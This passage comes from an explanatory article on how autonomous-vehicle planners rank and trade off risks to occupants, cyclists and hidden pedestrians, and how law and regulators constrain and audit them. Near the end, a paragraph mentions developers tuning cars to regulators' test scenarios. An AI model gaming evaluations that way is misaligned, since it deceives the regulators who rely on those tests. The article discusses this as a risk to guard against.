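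Lowering b_max from 8 to 6 cuts the gap to 32 metres. Traffic then flows more freely, but the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes at 8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. The formula also does not include injury, so a motorcyclist gets the same gap as a lorry with the same values.

### A child who may be behind the van

The distance formula requires an object to keep away from. To protect someone the car can't see, a planner has to allow for a person stepping out and keep the car slow enough to stop.

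Suppose that a child may appear 6 metres ahead, that the car takes 0.5 seconds to react, and that it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The highest speed v that allows a full stop satisfies

0.5v + v²/14 = 6

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for v gives about 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph. Impact speed rises steeply above that:

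| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 14 mph | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 12 mph |
| 20 mph | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 24 mph |

At 25 mph, the car covers 5.6 of the 6 metres before it starts to brake. Driving past a 50-metre row of parked cars at 14 mph instead of 25 takes 3.5 seconds longer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) assume a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s². Those values would lower the limit in this example to 10 mph. They simulated a car passing three parked recreational vehicles, with about 33 centimetres to spare, on a street with a 30 km/h limit.

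| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The extreme assumptions were slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint into the road. Under the moderate assumptions, a hidden person walks out at 1.6 metres per second, so the car slowed almost to a standstill beside each vehicle. It could still have hit a running child, because even young children can run at nearly twice that speed.

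A car can reduce the problem by leaving more room at the side, which gives it longer to react, and sensors on its front corners can detect what is behind an obstruction sooner. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that cities should remove roadside obstructions that block the view, or the public should openly accept that some of these collisions will happen. They don't think developers should make that decision alone.

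RSS lets a car rule out situations it classes as unreasonable, such as a hidden pedestrian moving faster than a set limit. A 2018 Mobileye document, which Graubohm and colleagues discuss, calls it "too defensive" to assume that someone may sprint out from behind any parked car. But the same document clears a car of responsibility only if the car stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues find this contradictory, because the speed condition can require a car to drive at under 10 km/h near parked vehicles.

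The Santa Monica robotaxi would probably have failed the second condition. By Waymo's account, it slowed from 17 mph to just under 6. If it braked steadily, it averaged about 11 mph, a speed the 9-year-old could have matched only by sprinting.

### Rules in order of rank

A rulebook is a list of driving rules in order of priority. In one example from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), an obstacle blocks the lane, and the car can either hit it or cross a double line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

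The planner compares two trajectories by the highest-ranked rule that either of them breaks. It chooses the one that breaks that rule less, and considers lower rules only if the two are tied. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) relaxes rules step by step according to their priority when it can't satisfy them all.

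*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested a ranking of six rules. The top rule kept the car out of a 10-by-4-metre zone around each of two other vehicles. The rules below it were to avoid crossing a solid line, avoid crossing a dashed line, line up with the lane, stay above a minimum speed and stay below a maximum speed. In one scenario the car could not satisfy all six, so it broke the minimum-speed rule and stopped instead of changing lanes.

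Engineers can also train a policy on a ranking of rules. If each of six rules is either kept or broken, they can set the penalties at 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule then adds a larger penalty than breaking all the other five, which add up to 31. But a rule that is only kept or broken has the same flaw as a flat collision penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on how bad the collision is.

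Engineers also have to decide how to handle rules of equal rank. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the planner compares trajectories by their largest violation within the rank. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.5 for coming too close to a pedestrian and 0.5 for coming too close to a van, while another scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the two clearance rules rank equally, the planner picks the first trajectory because 0.5 is less than 0.6. The pedestrian is worse off than under the second trajectory, although nobody ranked the van above the pedestrian.

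Different driving contexts also need different priorities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that tests planners against ranked rules, therefore offers its orderings only as reference baselines. It groups the rules under headings such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort. An engineer has to decide which situations change the order, and the car's perception system has to recognise them.

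### The weighing inside a threshold

If any risk to life outranks everything else, the car never moves. Even a careful trip puts pedestrians at slightly more risk than leaving the car parked, and under that rule no benefit to the passenger can make up for it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The planner therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a risk as acceptable. In the earlier example, the cyclist's risk was 0.010 in the close pass and 0.005 in the wide one. With a threshold of 0.02, both passes are acceptable, and a lower-ranked rule about progress could lead the car to pass closely. With a threshold of 0.007, only the wide pass is acceptable.

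Any threshold implies an exchange rate, just as a weight does. To illustrate with invented injury figures, suppose that a child steps out 6 metres ahead on one in a million passes along the row of parked cars, and that an impact at 24 mph seriously injures three children in ten. Over a million passes, driving at 25 mph instead of 14 saves about 970 hours and seriously injures 0.3 children on average. A regulator who sets the threshold high enough to allow 25 mph therefore accepts one seriously injured child for about every 3,200 hours saved.

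Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits and rules on following distance already set thresholds of this kind. An explicit threshold has advantages over a weight because the public can debate it as a single number and because no time saving can justify a risk above it when an acceptable alternative exists.

A limit on each manoeuvre doesn't cap the total risk, though. If the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision and a trip has 200 manoeuvres, 10 million trips could produce 200 collisions without any manoeuvre exceeding the limit. If the planner stops counting risk once it is below the limit, nothing in its calculation favours giving a cyclist more room, even when doing so has no drawback. The Munich planner avoids this by still adding up everyone's risk below its limit.

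### Crashes that other people cause

RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into obligations and permissions, notes that it would prevent all collisions if everyone followed it. But not all human drivers follow it, and they often run into driverless cars from behind.

A car can therefore follow the rules and still leave people in danger. In one RSS example, a pedestrian waits for a red light to change at a crosswalk. The car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and isn't responsible if they step out too late for it to stop. It also isn't responsible if it brakes needlessly, but no harder than b_max, and someone following too closely hits it.

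The fifth rule partly answers this objection. When another driver fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation, the car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. This duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, so it doesn't make the car slow down in advance. It also doesn't require the car to move slightly too close to a lorry to save a cyclist who has swerved into the car's path.

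Ranking rules by fault can make the problem worse. The rulebook paper gives an example in which avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that third parties cause. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into an empty parked car. Hitting the child would be the child's fault and hitting the parked car would be the self-driving car's fault, so a planner that applied only those two rules would hit the child. The paper describes its examples as synthetic, so this isn't evidence of what any company has installed. Engineers could avoid this result by ranking injuries first and considering fault only when the injuries are similar.

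### What German, EU and British law ranks

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Where harm is unavoidable, it put human life first and said cars should damage property or injure animals if that prevents injury to people. It prohibited distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and said programmers must not "offset victims against one another". But it also said programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these positions is to allow a design that lowers everyone's risk in advance, but not a decision to sacrifice a particular person.

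The commission added that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This rule supports protecting a pedestrian on the pavement from a car whose passengers chose to travel. It applies less clearly to a cyclist, who is also taking part in traffic.

Germany wrote some of these ideas into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must consider how important each one is and give human life "the highest priority". If the car must endanger one life or another, the system may not give either more weight because of personal characteristics.

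The ranking applies only when some harm is unavoidable, so it doesn't immobilize the car. But it also doesn't cover the small shifts of risk in ordinary driving, where most of the trade-offs arise. The ban on using personal characteristics wouldn't cover the failure that Li and colleagues found in research detectors, which missed children more often than adults. A planner using such a detector could give children less protection without using anyone's age.

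EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. Under the regulation, the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to that of people inside. In the example of the lorry and the cyclist, this seems to rule out giving the cyclist's life less weight than the occupant's, though it does not rule out giving it more.

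The EU regulation also requires "risk minimising behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists, including hidden ones. According to Graubohm and colleagues, it requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden area. They consider this physically impossible in some situations, but a car can do it if it approaches slowly enough, at about 14 mph or less in the 6-metre example. A strict reading would therefore set almost the same speed limit as requiring a full stop. When they wrote, however, the prescribed tests didn't include a child emerging from behind a parked vehicle, and the test pedestrians moved at only 5 km/h.

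Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard and leaves the details to a statement of safety principles that ministers must prepare. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with them than without. The first aim is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver. But a fleet could meet both aims while making passengers much safer and cyclists only slightly safer, unless the principles set separate standards for each group. The government is bringing the Act into effect in stages, and Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains that restrictions on advertising cars as "self-driving" begin on 7 January 2027.

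### UN and American rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The central requirement of the draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that a driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Like Britain's, this general standard doesn't determine how to divide the remaining risk.

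The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, they become UN Regulation No. 185, and a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada take part only under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that each country must put the rules adopted under the 1998 agreement through its own regulatory process.

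WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules will take effect in about a month, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected that in January 2027. The later date is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives member countries time to object after the UN notifies them.

The American vote therefore did not create binding rules in the United States. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA invited comments on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. State regulators can act sooner, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

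### Checking a learned system

A regulator can test for a priority with pairs of scenarios, even though it can't find one by reading a neural network's parameters. In the example of the lorry and the cyclist, the car switched positions at a weight of 0.3 on the cyclist's harm. A regulator could change the dangers on each side to create scenarios in which the car switches at 0.1, 0.3 or 1. If the car protects the cyclist in the first two but not the third, its implied weight lies between 0.3 and 1, which may breach the EU rule.

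However, the car acts on its own estimate of the danger. A car that underestimates the cyclist's risk by half can drive exactly like one that estimates the risk correctly but gives the cyclist half the weight. The test would show that the cyclist gets too little protection, but engineers would need to see the car's internal estimates to find out why.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may tune a car to the test scenarios, and that a simulator that accurately predicts accidents for one version of the software may not do so for the next. Regulators could keep some scenes secret, vary them at random and repeat a sample on a track. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such runs. Track tests in which a pedestrian dummy emerges from hiding also need careful timing. A self-driving car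 chooses its own speed, so if the dummy comes out at a fixed moment, the car may miss it without having reacted.

A regulator can check whether a car follows the RSS rules without examining its software, because the rules don't depend on how engineers built it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that cars following the RSS rules for distance along a lane don't collide. From the same mathematical model, it derived monitors that check whether simulated cars comply. A similar monitor could check a learned policy's logs for gaps that were too small, but only around objects the car had detected.

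The UN rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must support the safety case with virtual, track and road tests and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. To make priorities easier to verify, a regulator could ask the manufacturer to include its risk thresholds, its assumptions about people the car can't see, and separate results for occupants, pedestrians and cyclists. An auditor could then test whether the car drives as the manufacturer says.

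The cars could also log their risk estimates. In their simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues recorded the risk from every road user's perspective, even when the planner used only the car's own. With such logs from a real fleet, a regulator could add up the predicted collisions with cyclists and compare the total with the actual number. If the predicted total was 2 and 10 collisions occurred, chance would be a poor explanation, because a correct forecast would be that far off only about once in 20,000 times. If 3 occurred, the regulator could conclude very little.

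An end-to-end network may not calculate a risk for each person, so the regulator might have to run a separate risk model on the car's recordings. Even a complete log would leave out anyone the car failed to detect. Auditors could find them only by searching the raw sensor data with a better detector or comparing it with footage from a roadside camera.
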